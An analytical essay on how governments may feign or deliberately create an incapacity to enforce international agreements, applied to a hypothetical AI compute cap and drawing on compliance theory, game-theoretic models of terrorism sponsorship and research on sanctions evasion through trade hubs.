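# Feigned Incapacity and Deliberate Lax Enforcement in International Agreements, and What They Mean for AI

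## What separates a state that cannot enforce a rule from one that will not?

International agreements often oblige governments to control what private people and firms do. A government can break such an agreement through inaction. It lets a firm do what the agreement forbids, takes the benefit, and tells its partners that it lacked the means to intervene. A state feigns incapacity when it claims it cannot enforce a rule that it could enforce but prefers not to. Partners find claims of incapacity hard to dismiss because many states that make them are being honest.

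In a hypothetical case, a group of states agrees to cap compute, the processing power (mostly from specialised chips) that developers use to train and run AI systems. A company in one member state, Arland, trains a model with three times the permitted amount, and foreign analysts notice the electricity use. Arland's government replies that it has a law against this, but that its six inspectors cover about forty data centres and could not have caught the company's false returns. All of this might be true, but Arland's leaders might also have wanted the model and hired six inspectors when they could have hired sixty.

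The agreement depends on Arland's government because nobody else may search a building or fine a company on Arland's territory. Some treaties don't require a government to police private parties. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives the example of the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests. Only states test nuclear weapons, and any state, however poor, can refrain. But if a treaty calls for a 30 percent cut in sulphur dioxide, which comes from power stations and cars, the government must pass a law, write detailed regulations and then make thousands of private parties obey them. A cap on private training runs is like the sulphur rule. It depends on enforcement capacity, meaning the laws, staff, money, information and territorial control that a state needs to enforce a rule. A gap in any of these can both cause a breach and provide the excuse for it.

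### Four conditions behind the same breach

A state has a real incapacity when it would enforce the rule if it had the means. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required its parties to report their yearly consumption of chlorofluorocarbons. Four years later only about half had fully done so. A group of experts found that most of the silent states were developing countries that lacked the technical knowledge to collect the figures. Rich states fail too. Inspectors in Iraq discovered that its nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where, as Chayes and Chayes put it, the will and ability to control such exports were "presumably at their highest". (The "presumably" matters. The purchases show that the controls failed, and they leave open how hard anyone had tried.)

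A state may also fail to enforce a rule because it is a low priority. The state could enforce the rule and gains little from the breach, but it has assigned its officials to other work. This probably explains much neglected treaty paperwork, though diplomats explaining missing reports tend to cite both low priority and weak bureaucracy, and the two are hard to separate. Similarly, American highway police rarely stop drivers who are less than about ten miles an hour over the limit.

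Tolerance for gain, or deliberate lax enforcement, is when a state knows about violations and leaves them alone because it profits from them. The documented case is fishing. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes years of poor compliance with the weakly enforced agreements of eleven international fisheries commissions. Monitoring catches costs money, so capacity played some part. But developed states were often the main violators, and scholars agree that they could have monitored catches if they had thought it was in their interest. These states saw little reason to hold their own fishermen to rules that other countries' fishermen would break.

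Covert sponsorship goes further, because the state secretly helps the private party break the rule. Arland would be doing this if its security service steered chips to the company through a front firm and asked to use the model in return. Two older cases each have one of the two elements, secrecy and a private party. Between the world wars, Japan secretly built warships well above their declared size, in breach of the Washington Naval Treaty, but it did so with its own navy. The Nixon administration worked openly through private companies. World trade rules forbade import quotas, so American trade lawyers devised an arrangement in which Japanese steelmakers "volunteered" to limit their sales, and whether that broke the rules is still arguable. A state that acts secretly through a private party gains plausible deniability, meaning that nobody can show its involvement well enough to justify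 holding it responsible.

Tolerance and sponsorship are both strategic defection, which means breaking an agreement on purpose for advantage, whether by acting or by letting others act. Low priority is harder to classify, because a state that has not got round to enforcing a rule "will not" enforce it in the literal sense but does not intend to undermine the agreement. From abroad, incapacity, low priority, tolerance and sponsorship can all look the same, because other states may see only that a company exceeded the cap and its government did not stop it. The government knows its own capacity better than its partners do, and formal models of why a state would misreport its capacity start from that private knowledge.

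### Chosen incapacity

Arland's six inspectors do not fit neatly under any of the four conditions. Suppose the government kept the inspectorate small so that the excuse would stay true. Arland then really cannot check forty data centres in the month of the illegal training run, and a foreign auditor who counted the staff would confirm it. This is chosen incapacity. Unlike a state that only feigns incapacity and could act today, Arland cannot act because of a choice it made two budgets ago.

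Arland could not have enforced the rule in the week of the breach, but it could have in the year parliament set the inspectorate's budget. A government's earlier choices can leave it without information as well as staff. If it never asks power companies which customers use the most electricity, it will be sincerely surprised later, even though it chose not to know.

Asking why the inspectorate's budget is small does not settle the question, though, because the reason is usually mundane. A finance ministry that underfunds food safety and tax collection will also underfund the compute inspectorate, without considering the treaty. When officials do underfund an inspectorate to avoid enforcing a treaty, they seldom write that down.

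In the fisheries record, states that could have afforded monitoring did not buy it, which comes close to chosen incapacity. The design of trade agreements offers a parallel. Downs and colleagues argue that political leaders set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to leave themselves room to cheat when a domestic lobby will pay for it. This is their explanation of a pattern, not something leaders have admitted, and it concerns penalties between states. But a leader who wants weak penalties abroad for this reason could also want a weak inspectorate at home.

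Menkhaus argues that the most important analytic task is to judge how much capacity and how much will a fragile state's leaders have. He calls governments that are willing but unable a "tame problem", suited to conventional aid. Chosen incapacity is not tame in that sense, because the government has a use for the shortage that aid would remove. It can also occur in states that have not collapsed. Patrick (2017), in *Civil Wars & Transnational Threats*, worries less about war-torn countries than about relatively functional ones that keep the outward forms of sovereignty while corruption and winner-take-all politics weaken their institutions. He writes about terrorism, organised crime and epidemics rather than treaty breaches, but his argument gives reason to doubt that a bad enforcement record simply reflects poverty.

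### A state is several actors

Saying that Arland "cannot" or "will not" enforce a rule treats it as a single decision-maker. Chayes and Chayes observe that a bureaucracy usually contains both supporters and opponents of a treaty, and that the opponents tend to surface during implementation, when they argue over what the words require. Many agencies can be involved. For one ozone negotiation, the State Department drafted the American position, and nine other departments, agencies and councils then cleared it.

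In Arland, the digital ministry might want to inspect the company, while the province that depends on the company's taxes delays the permits and the security service, which uses the company's models, asks the ministry to drop the matter. A ministry official who tells a foreign counterpart "we could not get in" is telling the truth about the ministry, but whether Arland could have got in depends on who else had the power to act. If the constitution gives the province a veto that the capital cannot override, the case leans towards real incapacity. If the prime minister could easily overrule the security service and has not, the case is tolerance, however hard the ministry tried. International lawyers assess the state as a whole under the standard of due diligence, a duty to make reasonable efforts to prevent harm by private parties.

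Internal division also changes what outsiders can achieve. Money for inspectors strengthens the ministry against its rivals. A penalty on the whole country may do the same, or it may discredit the people who argued for joining the agreement.

### The dispute over why states fail to comply

Scholars of international relations have argued since the early 1990s about whether states that fail to enforce a rule more often cannot or will not. Tallberg describes two camps in *Paths to Compliance*. Management theorists would solve the problem with help and clearer rules, while enforcement theorists rely on monitoring and sanctions.

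Abram Chayes, a Harvard law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former Under Secretary of the US Air Force, wrote a founding text of the management view. They concede that nobody can verify how well states comply with agreements in general, so "states mostly obey" and "states obey when it suits them" are both assumptions. They choose the first because it is more useful to anyone who wants to improve compliance, and they give three reasons for finding it plausible. Recalculating the national interest for each decision takes time and effort, so officials follow the existing rule. The parties also spend years negotiating their interests into the text. Finally, governments draft agreements carefully, which would be pointless if they felt no obligation to follow them.

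Where states do fall short, Chayes and Chayes mostly blame ambiguous wording, limited capacity, and the time that social and economic change takes. They treat these as defences in the legal sense, which a state may plead if it acts in good faith. They think wilful breach is rare, citing "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs" and, in a footnote, a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane. Keohane reviewed two hundred years of American foreign relations and identified only forty theoretically interesting cases in which a commitment had become inconvenient and compliance was seriously in question. The survey covers one country, and it counts hard decisions about whether to comply rather than breaches.

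Their remedy is stricter than its reputation suggests. Partners offer technical and financial help, clarify the rule and demand explanations, which removes excuses one at a time until a deliberate violator has none left. Their example is the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The treaty on missile defences required early-warning radars to be on the edge of the national territory, and this one was seven hundred kilometres from the border. Moscow maintained for years that the radar tracked objects in space, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the installation.

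Downs and colleagues do not dispute that states generally comply with treaties, but they argue that a high compliance rate may show only that the treaties require little. In their analogy, a school board member finds equally few wrong notes at concerts in two districts and concludes that cutting rehearsals in one of them did no harm. She has missed that the orchestra with fewer rehearsals switched to easier pieces. States likewise avoid signing treaties they expect to be broken. Downs and colleagues propose measuring a treaty's depth, the extent to which it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

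They support this with a repeated game. Two states start from tariffs of 100 percent and agree to equal cuts. Each would do best if the other cut its tariff and it did not, so the agreement survives only if a cheat expects to lose the benefits of cooperation for long enough afterwards. In simplified form, cheating does not pay when

G ≤ B(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

where G is the one-period gain from cheating, B is the loss in each period of punishment, T is the number of such periods, and δ is the weight a state puts on the next period relative to this one. They set δ at 0.95. As the agreed cuts deepen, G grows faster than B, so T has to rise. A 5 percent cut needs two periods of punishment. But with δ at 0.95 the sum in brackets can never exceed 19, even if the punishment lasts for ever, so there is a deepest treaty that any threat can hold together. In their example it is a cut of 37.19 percent.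 The figures depend on the assumed payoffs. What carries over to Arland is that a cap which merely records what companies were going to use anyway gives its government almost nothing to gain from a breach, while a cap that bites gives it a great deal.

The two camps sometimes read the same treaty in opposite ways. Chayes and Chayes see the Montreal Protocol as a case of willing states that needed help, while Downs and colleagues cite economists who found that it largely codified cuts polluters were already prepared to make. Both camps also discuss oil tankers. Limits on how much oil a ship could discharge failed for over twenty years, but a 1978 rule requiring separate ballast tanks achieved nearly perfect compliance. Chayes and Chayes stress that a tank is easy to check. Downs and colleagues reply that a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator some $20,000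 a day. Both explanations seem right, because the rule needed both violations that inspectors could detect and a penalty for them.

Downs and colleagues also admit that some deep arms agreements, such as the one that removed intermediate-range missiles from Europe, had no enforcement provisions, although the collapse of the Soviet system makes the depth of these agreements hard to judge. A later review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), partly supports both camps. It synthesised 224 studies and found that enforcement mechanisms were the only adjustable design feature that could potentially make treaties work better in fields such as the environment and human rights. It also found that successful treaties worked through socialisation and norms. The review measured treaties' effects in the world rather than whether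 states complied with them.

A follower of Chayes and Chayes would provisionally accept Arland's plea and offer to train and pay for more inspectors. That is the right response to a country that lacks capacity, like those that could not count their chlorofluorocarbons. But if Arland is tolerating the company's conduct for gain, the money will pay for inspectors whom the government tells not to inspect. The process is also slow. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar took years to resolve, and the radar remained in place throughout. A company can finish a training run in far less time.

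A follower of Downs and colleagues would ask what Arland stood to gain and set a penalty that outweighs the gain. This approach suits the fishing states. But it assumes that the breach was a choice, so if a government truly lacks the means to comply, the penalty punishes it without producing compliance. A penalty may also be unavailable, because a major power that dislikes a penalty clause can often keep it out of the text. Hovi and Skodvin (2017), in *Why the United States Supports International Enforcement for Some Treaties but not for Others*, argue that the United States backs enforcement mainly where it would change other countries' conduct more than its own.

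Evidence from the European Union, where the Commission can take member states to court, suggests that real cases mix inability with unwillingness. Börzel, Hofmann and Panke (2011), in *Policy Matters But How?*, report that models combining a state's power with its capacity explain a good part of whether violations occur and how quickly they end. Börzel (2012) notes that Portugal tends to settle early once caught, while Italy and Belgium hold out even after a second conviction. Portugal is the poorest of the three, so a shortage of money cannot fully explain the difference, though clumsy administration might explain part of it. Tallberg, also studying the European Union, concludes that help and coercion work best together. When the incapacity is chosen, both seem nearly essential. Paying for the inspectors removes the excuse, but Arland's government will let them into the data centre only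 if the breach is no longer worth more to it than the agreement.

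## Why can a false claim of inability pay?

A government that says it is unable to comply can gain in two ways if its partners believe it. They hold back punishment, and they may also send money or soften the terms of the agreement. The most detailed models of both gains are about terrorism. In these models, a government suffers attacks from foreign soil and has to judge whether the state there is helping the attackers or failing to stop them.

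Policy analysts usually advise governments to punish states that sponsor terrorists and to cooperate with weak states that only host them. Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues (2016), in *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*, point out that this advice gives every sponsor a reason to pretend to be a weak host. They use a game-theoretic model to work out when the pretense succeeds and how a government that expects it should respond.

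### The sponsor and the host

The players are a government, an armed group that attacks it, and the foreign state where the group is based. A sponsor wants the group to win, and a host wants it to lose. The government does not know which of the two it faces. Five quantities drive the result:

- Ω is the government's belief, before any attack, that the foreign state is a sponsor. A value of 0.45 means 45 percent.
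- p is the group's chance of getting what it wants if the foreign state neither helps nor hinders it.
- b is the foreign state's capacity, from 1 for a very weak state to 2 for a rich and powerful one.
- k is what a sponsor spends on supporting the group.
- φ is the value of the economic ties between the government and the foreign state.

If the foreign state is a sponsor, the state decides whether the group attacks, while in a host state the group decides for itself. The government sees the attack but not who ordered it, and then either imposes sanctions on the state or keeps trading with it.

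A sponsor's help raises the group's chance of success from p to bp, while a host's policing lowers it to p/b. Sanctions drain the resources of either kind of state. A sponsor can then give less help, so its group's chance falls from bp to (b − 1)p. A host's police are weaker, so the chance of the group it is fighting rises from p/b to p/(b − 1). The foreign state loses φ from sanctions and the government loses bφ, because the model assumes that trade with a more capable country is worth more.

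The paper illustrates this with p = 0.3, φ = 0.18, k = 0.35 and a loss to the group of 0.25 from fighting. These values are not estimated from data. For a foreign state with a middling capacity of 1.4, sanctions reduce the group's chance of success from 0.42 to 0.12 if the state is a sponsor, but raise it from 0.21 to 0.75 if the state is a host. Either way, the government loses about 0.25 in trade, on a scale where defeating the group is worth 1.

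Sanctioning a real sponsor therefore gains the government 0.30 and costs it 0.25, a net benefit of about 0.05. Sanctioning an honest host by mistake costs it about 0.79. One mistake undoes some sixteen correct decisions, so the government should impose sanctions only if it is very sure. The exact threshold, which the paper writes as Ω*, is

Ω* = [p + (b − 1)b²φ] / [p(1 − b + b²)]

and at b = 1.4 it comes to about 94 percent. The government compares this threshold with its belief after it has seen the attack.

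The sponsor needs to stay below that figure. Supporting the group costs it 0.35 and yields 0.42, a net gain of 0.07. If sanctions follow, it has a net loss of 0.41. It therefore has a strong reason to resemble a host, which takes no effort in this model. No player makes a statement during the game. A sponsor and a host would both deny involvement, so the government would learn nothing from a denial. Sponsors get their cover from the honest hosts, whose territory produces the same attacks.

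Pakistan is the paper's main example. After the attacks of September 2001, its leader, Pervez Musharraf, pledged to help the United States against the Taliban and al-Qaeda, and American aid followed. By 2004 the Taliban were attacking from Pakistan's border areas. Musharraf may have needed more help, or he may have been passing some of it to the militants. The first explanation fits the fact that thousands of Pakistani soldiers had died fighting the Taliban and that Musharraf had survived several assassination attempts. For the second, Bapat and colleagues cite leaked documents and intelligence reports alleging that Pakistani officials warned militants of American strikes and chose not to arrest them. They lean towards the view that Pakistan sponsored the militants, but concede that "we may never know" what it did with the aid.

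### Too weak to suspect, too valuable to punish

The government can see how capable the foreign state is, and this gives it some evidence of the state's motive. In the paper's example, a state with b below 1.167 does not benefit on balance from sponsoring the group, because it is too weak to add much to the group's strength. A government attacked from such a state therefore concludes that the state is a host rather than a sponsor. Bapat and colleagues mention the Democratic Republic of the Congo under Joseph Kabila, which did not control much of its own territory and so probably wasn't directing the Hutu militias that operated there against Rwanda.

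Above b = 1.667, the host is strong enough to deter the group from fighting, so an attack reveals that the host is sponsoring the group. But sanctions on a host that strong would hurt the government more than they help it, so it does nothing. The host therefore escapes sanctions even if no one believes its excuse. In the 1990s the United States suspected that al-Qaeda drew money from Saudi charities with official knowledge, which the Saudi government denied. The United States did not impose sanctions. On the paper's interpretation, it feared higher petrol prices and a fall in Saudi purchases of American debt more than it feared a sponsored al-Qaeda.

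That result comes from the assumption that sanctions cost the government bφ. If they cost φ regardless of the state's capacity, the cost would stay at 0.18 while the gain is always 0.30, so punishing a known sponsor would be worthwhile at every value of b in the example. Strong states therefore escape punishment because they are valuable to trade with. A capable state that nobody depends on would not have the same protection.

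A false claim of weakness is therefore most useful to states of middling strength, which are strong enough to help the group but too weak for their guilt to be obvious. Against these states, the government cannot follow a fixed rule. If it always imposed sanctions after an attack, sponsors would stop, and the remaining attacks would come from hosts, which it does not want to punish. If it never did, every sponsor would attack. In equilibrium it imposes sanctions only occasionally. If the government begins 95 percent sure it faces a sponsor and b is 1.4, the paper's formulas imply that a sponsor launches attacks about 86 percent of the time and that sanctions follow an attack about 15 percent of the time, just often enough to reduce the sponsor's expected gain to zero.

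If the government begins only 45 percent sure, sponsors always attack and sanctions follow about 7 percent of the time. More frequent sanctions would backfire. They would weaken the police in honest host states, so the groups those police were chasing would attack in order to provoke sanctions.

India's responses to Pakistan show that an excuse can work once and fail later. After militants attacked the Indian parliament in 2001, Pakistan said the militants had acted on their own, and India's government appeared to accept this once Musharraf promised to rein them in. Pakistan blamed "nonstate actors" again after the Mumbai attacks of 2008, but this time India did not accept the explanation and suspended talks on territory and trade. Neither decision proves what Pakistan had done, and if its officials were telling the truth in 2008, the suspension helped the attackers.

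### What moves the threshold

Requiring 94 percent confidence before imposing sanctions is close to never imposing them. But the figure depends on the government's own loss from sanctions and the damage they do to an honest host, and both could differ in another setting. The paper gives the formula and one set of values. The other figures in the table are not in the paper and come from applying the formula to different values, with p at 0.3 and b at 1.4.

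| Assumption | Confidence needed before sanctioning |
|---|---|
| The paper's example | 94% |
| Economic ties worth half as much (φ = 0.09) | 79% |
| Sanctions do not weaken an honest host | 84% |
| Both changes together | 42% |

When sanctions leave a host's policing intact, the formula simplifies to bφ/p, which is what the government loses by imposing sanctions divided by what it gains from sanctioning a real sponsor. Neither change has much effect alone, but together they allow the government to act on a suspicion that is more likely wrong than right, because a mistake now leaves it 0.13 worse off and a correct decision leaves it 0.17 better off.

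The formula only makes sense for b above 1.3. Below that, the term for a group in a sanctioned host state, p/(b − 1), exceeds 1, which is impossible for a probability. The paper caps bp but not this term, so the part of its example between 1.167 and 1.3 deserves little weight.

Some of the model's other assumptions are also strong. A sanctioned sponsor leaves the group worse off than it would be with no help (0.12 against 0.30), and a sanctioned host leaves it far better off than if the host had never policed it (0.75 against 0.30). If sanctions instead only cancelled a sponsor's help, bringing the group from 0.42 back to 0.30, the gain of 0.12 would be smaller than the cost of 0.25, so even complete certainty would not justify sanctions. The 94 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of how sure real governments ought to be. The exercise does show that the required confidence depends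 heavily on how much a wrongly accused state suffers and how that suffering affects the accuser.

### The test against American sanctions

Bapat and colleagues tested the prediction that sanctions are most likely against states of middling capacity. They studied American sanctions from 1970 to 2005 against countries where terrorists had attacked American interests, excluding NATO allies and other major powers. This gave 85 target states and, by their count, 3,725 dyad-years, each pairing the United States with one target in one year. That is more than 85 countries can produce in 36 years, and the article does not explain the excess. The regressions use between 2,570 and 2,829 observations. The United States imposed sanctions 164 times.

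They measured capacity in four ways, two based on income per head and two on a government's ability to mobilise its population. On all four measures, the likelihood of sanctions first rose and then fell as capacity increased, controlling for trade, population, type of regime, civil war and voting at the United Nations. The number of attacks on American interests in a country had no statistically significant effect. If sanctions were simply a reaction to harm, more attacks should have made them more likely, though the result doesn't rule out a modest effect.

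The pattern fits the model, but the test is loose because it counts sanctions imposed for any reason. The justification is that governments may punish suspected sponsors for a different stated reason, as the United States perhaps did when it sanctioned Syria over drug trafficking in the mid-1990s, although Syria seldom figured as important in that trade. But the same data set records only 15 cases between 1945 and 2005 in which any government sanctioned a host of transnational terrorists, so most of the 164 must have had other stated purposes. The hump in the data could also have other causes. For example, Washington may have little to gain from sanctioning very poor countries over anything.

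The estimates are also imprecise at the highest levels of capacity, where the claim that strong states escape punishment has to be tested. The data show whom the United States punished, but they don't measure what American officials believed about these states, so they don't establish that doubt about motives was the reason.

### When partners expect more of a strong government

*Sabotaging the Peace* (Kydd and Walter, 2002) models a peace process in which moderates on two sides negotiate while extremists on one side try to wreck the talks with violence. The attacks damage trust most when the other side thinks the moderates on the extremists' side are strong enough to stop them, because it then takes an attack as a sign of bad faith. If it thinks those moderates are weak, it already expects some attacks and learns little from one more.

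The Israeli–Palestinian peace process is one example. In 1993 and 1994 few Israelis thought that the Palestinian leader Yasir Arafat could control Hamas, and its bombings did not stop the negotiations. In January 1996 Arafat won a landslide election and looked much stronger. When Hamas resumed its attacks the next month, Israeli support for the process fell sharply, and the government that had negotiated with him lost office in May.

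Strength thus makes a state easier to blame in both models. The models differ on what blame leads to, because punishing a strong state can do the punisher more harm than tolerating it. Sanctions on Saudi Arabia would have hurt the United States through oil and interest rates, while Israeli voters who lost faith in Arafat could simply elect a different government.

Kydd and Walter also give a reason for caution about inferring bad faith from a government's failure. The government may look unwilling because extremists attacked in order to create that impression.

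### Help that depends on the problem

Partners who accept a plea of incapacity often send aid, which tempts the recipient to let the problem continue. *Transnational Terrorism, US Military Aid, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* (Bapat 2011) models a host state that receives American military aid because terrorists operate on its territory, and that will lose the aid once they are gone. Such a host has little incentive to eliminate the terrorists, even if it has no sympathy for them.

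In the 2016 model, every host does what it can, so this kind of host does not appear. It resembles a government that tolerates violations for gain, except that the gain comes from the partner who wants the violations to stop. The donor may knowingly keep paying, because the aid also discourages the host from hurting American interests by making a deal with the group.

Kim, Li and Sandler (2021), in *Resident Terrorist Groups, Military Aid, and Moral Hazard*, checked whether this holds for other donors. They followed terrorist groups from the 1990s to 2013 and estimated how much longer a typical group would last in a country with an average amount of a donor's aid than in one with none. Groups lasted 30 to 35 percent longer with American, British or French aid, and 128 percent longer with German aid. In the British, French and German cases, aid from all the other donors combined shortened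 the groups' lives, but not by enough to cancel the main donor's effect. One explanation they offer is that the smaller donors had varied reasons for giving, so recipients did not expect to lose that money when the terrorists disappeared.

Long-lived terrorist groups also attract aid, so the direction of cause is hard to establish. Kim and colleagues try to isolate the effect of aid by using changes in the donor's total government spending, which should affect a foreign terrorist group only through aid. This helps establish the direction of cause, but it can't show what recipients intended. *Negative Returns*, a statistical study of 106 countries between 1986 and 2011, suggests a more mundane explanation. American military aid did not improve recipients' state capacity and was associated with worse political institutions. A government whose institutions are getting worse may fail to defeat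 a terrorist group without having decided to spare it.

### Paying for a partner's enforcement

Both models of sponsors and hosts involve hidden motives. Wolford and Rider (2024), in *Weak sovereignty and interstate war*, find that governments may not enforce what they sign even without deception. In their model, a foreign state and a home government divide something of value. Some of the home government's subjects, such as soldiers, smugglers or firms, can break the deal for private gain. The harsher the terms, the more they gain by breaking it. The home government can deter them by spending money on monitoring and penalties.

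The government enforces only while this costs less than its own share of the damage from violations. In one of the article's numerical examples, the government bears 40 percent of that damage. The subjects comply without enforcement as long as the foreign state takes no more than a quarter of the total. Between a quarter and a half, the government enforces compliance. Beyond a half, it accepts the deal but lets the subjects break it. If it bore only 20 percent of the damage, it would stop enforcing at three-eighths (calculated from the article's formula). The same calculation covers both "cannot" and "will not", since a government with a tiny budget finds enforcement costly and one that suffers little from violations has little reason to pay for it.

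The foreign state can respond by offering milder terms, which amounts to subsidizing enforcement, by tolerating small violations, or by going to war. Wolford and Rider count NATO members' efforts to secure the Red Army's peaceful withdrawal from East Germany as a subsidy. Their example of war is the American expedition into Mexico in 1916, after President Venustiano Carranza failed to stop Pancho Villa's men from raiding across the border. Subsidies work best when violations hurt the home government too, as smuggling does when it deprives both sides of customs revenue. When nearly all the harm falls abroad, the home government's promise to enforce is less credible, even with a subsidy.

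In this model everyone can see what enforcement costs, so nobody can lie about it, but the model still indicates what a lie would be worth. In another of the article's examples, the foreign state would keep 40 percent of the total if the home government's subjects obeyed without enforcement. Because they don't, it settles for about 36 percent, and doubling the cost of enforcement in the formula lowers that to 33 percent. So if the home government could persuade the foreign state that enforcement cost twice as much as it did, it would get better terms and keep the difference. The gain is small in this example, but the home government gets it while everyone is still keeping the agreement.

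### From terrorism to treaties

Arland, the hypothetical country whose six inspectors missed an oversized training run, benefits from the same cover as the sponsor. Other members of the agreement may also have six inspectors but no wish to cheat, so Arland's partners have to weigh the harm of accusing an honest government against the harm of indulging a dishonest one. Arland's assurances should not affect that judgement much, because it would give the same ones whether or not it was cheating.

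In the model, a government trusts weak states because sponsorship is expensive and they gain little from it. This reasoning applies less well to tolerance, which can cost a state nothing. A state that looks away while a company trains a forbidden AI model spends no money on it and may collect taxes. If k is zero, the lower limit of k/p falls to zero and even the weakest state profits, including one too poor to run a secret programme of its own.

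The model also assumes that partners know a state's capacity and are unsure only of its motive. But an inspectorate is easier to shrink than an army. A state that deliberately shrank its inspectorate would therefore look like one of the weak states that partners do not suspect. A partner that judged the state's motive by its number of inspectors would be relying on a figure the state controls.

The gap between punishing a sponsor and punishing a host may be narrower under a treaty on computing power. Cutting a poor country's oil revenue can plausibly leave it unable to pay its soldiers, but a country refused more advanced chips would still have its six inspectors, and they would have fewer new machines to watch. The relevant figure is then closer to the 84 percent in the table than to 94, and it falls further if the sale was worth little to the seller. Broad trade sanctions that cut the inspectorate's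 budget would bring back the original problem of punishment weakening enforcement. Provocation is also less of a worry, since a company seldom gains when other countries punish its home state.

Other differences make a treaty harder to protect. A bombing is public, while a training run may go unnoticed, so partners can be unsure whether a breach occurred, as well as what the motive was. Arland's government might also enjoy the model's benefits while its neighbours bear most of the risk. In Wolford and Rider's terms, that makes a subsidy for enforcement less likely to work.

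Countries that can host large data centres are also seldom the weakest, because they need reliable electricity and investors who trust the local courts. Those investors often come from the countries that would have to impose the penalty. Partners in an AI agreement may therefore face fewer cases like Congo's than like Saudi Arabia's, where they suspect the government with good reason but would hurt their own companies by acting on the suspicion.

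## How do trade hubs let controlled goods pass through?

When one country refuses to sell something to another, the buyer can often get it through a third. A company in the third country orders the goods, is listed as the customer, and sends them on. Transshipment, which means sending goods through an intermediate country, is mostly legal and ordinary. It becomes diversion when controlled goods reach a user or country other than the one declared or licensed. The hub's government then resembles the foreign state in the terrorism models, because outsiders cannot tell whether it is unable to stop the goods or lets them through because it benefits from the trade.

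### A crate in a free zone

Suppose a German firm makes a machine tool that it may not sell to Russia, and a trading company in Dubai orders one. The trading company may have little more than a licence, a bank account and a rented desk. The German firm files an export declaration naming Dubai as the destination, perhaps with the buyer's written promise not to resell to Russia. The tool arrives in a free zone, an area usually beside a port or airport where firms can store, repack and reship goods without paying import duty. The trading company then finds a new buyer, files a re-export declaration and ships the tool to them.

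Customs officers in the hub may have the power to open the crate, but they have little reason to. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) points out that customs services watch imports most closely because they collect taxes on them. No import duty is due on goods passing through a free zone. An officer who does look compares the contents with the declaration. If they match, and the hub's own law does not restrict the product, the officer has no grounds to hold it, even if German law restricts it. Product codes also leave some room for misdeclaration. For example, EU sanctions on Russia cover X-ray machines for non-medical uses but not those for dentists, and the two have neighbouring codes.

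Officials can deliberately fail to stop controlled goods at several points without breaking a rule. The company registrar need not ask who owns or controls a new firm, and the customs officer can accept the product code on the form without checking it. A ministry can answer a foreign government's query about a shipment after the shipment has left. Hubs compete on speed, so many of these rules were probably lax before sanctions became a concern.

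Connections between the companies are sometimes easy to find. The United States had already sanctioned Interstyle Plus, a Kyrgyz firm, and its Russian partner Alliance over purchases of Czech machine tools. The Insider, in *EU bans sale of CNC machines to Kyrgyzstan*, reports that the two firms' founders had competed on the same fishing team.

The best-known older case is the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani metallurgist who sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. In October 2003 Western governments had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy on its way from Dubai to Libya, and inspectors found centrifuge parts on board. A Malaysian engineering company had made the parts for a Dubai businessman who worked with Khan. The company said it thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and the Malaysian police accepted this. Malaysia then had no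 comprehensive law on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses. In 2010 it passed the Strategic Trade Act, which also covers transit, transshipment and brokering. The seven-year delay could reflect reluctance to burden a trading economy, or only a crowded legislative agenda.

*Illuminating the Role of Third-Country Jurisdictions in Sanctions Evasion and Avoidance (SEA)* (2023) lists several conditions that help a country serve as a hub, including good logistics, easy entry for the sanctioned country's citizens, and limits on what the sanctioning states can enforce in the hub. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has a very large container port, and Russians can move there and open companies fairly easily. A country can meet these conditions without its government deciding to help anyone evade sanctions.

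### What the trade earns

Hubs earn money from port charges, warehouse rents, company fees and the traders' margins. For Kyrgyzstan and Armenia, Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that the extra trade from Western economies in 2022 equalled 8 to 11 percent of annual GDP. Including extra imports from China and Türkiye raises the Kyrgyz figure to as much as 90 percent.

These percentages measure the value of the goods, most of which goes to the manufacturers. But even a thin margin on so much trade is a lot for a small economy, and gives its government a strong motive to tolerate the trade. If we assume for illustration that Kyrgyz firms kept five cents on each dollar, trade worth 90 percent of GDP would bring in 4.5 percent of GDP. The average price of goods that Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan exported to Russia also rose by about 70 percent, though part of that reflects a shift towards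 more expensive products.

### How much reached Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, the United States, Japan and others banned exports to Russia of thousands of products, from semiconductors to ski suits. China, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and the Central Asian states did not join the bans.

Chupilkin and colleagues studied monthly product-level trade from January 2017 to December 2023. They compared exports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods before and after the sanctions, both to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan and to the rest of the world. This comparison removes the effect of, for example, a general boom in Kyrgyz demand, which would have raised imports of both kinds of goods. EU and British exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose some 25 to 45 percent more than exports of other goods. The three countries' exports of sanctioned goods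 to Russia more than tripled relative to other goods. The new routes took only two to four months to appear.

About half of the extra European exports to these countries were never recorded as arriving. The usual land route from Europe to Central Asia crosses Russia, and a lorry with papers for Bishkek can unload there. The shipment then appears in European customs records but not in Kyrgyz ones. Before the war, the export and import records nearly matched. In 2022 and 2023, more than $2 billion of goods a year were recorded as exports but not as imports. For one category of engine parts, recorded arrivals in Armenia and Kyrgyzstan fell from 95 percent of recorded exports in 2021 to 17 percent in 2022. Trade between the EU and India, which has no land border with Russia's customs union, showed no such gap.

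For these goods the Kyrgyz government has a fairly good excuse, because its customs officers had nothing to inspect. It could have noticed the gap by comparing its import figures with Europe's export figures, but so could the EU. The EU allowed its exporters to send dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) through Russia until February 2023. After it restricted this, the missing trade in dual-use goods declined relative to other goods, without the need for Kyrgyz cooperation.

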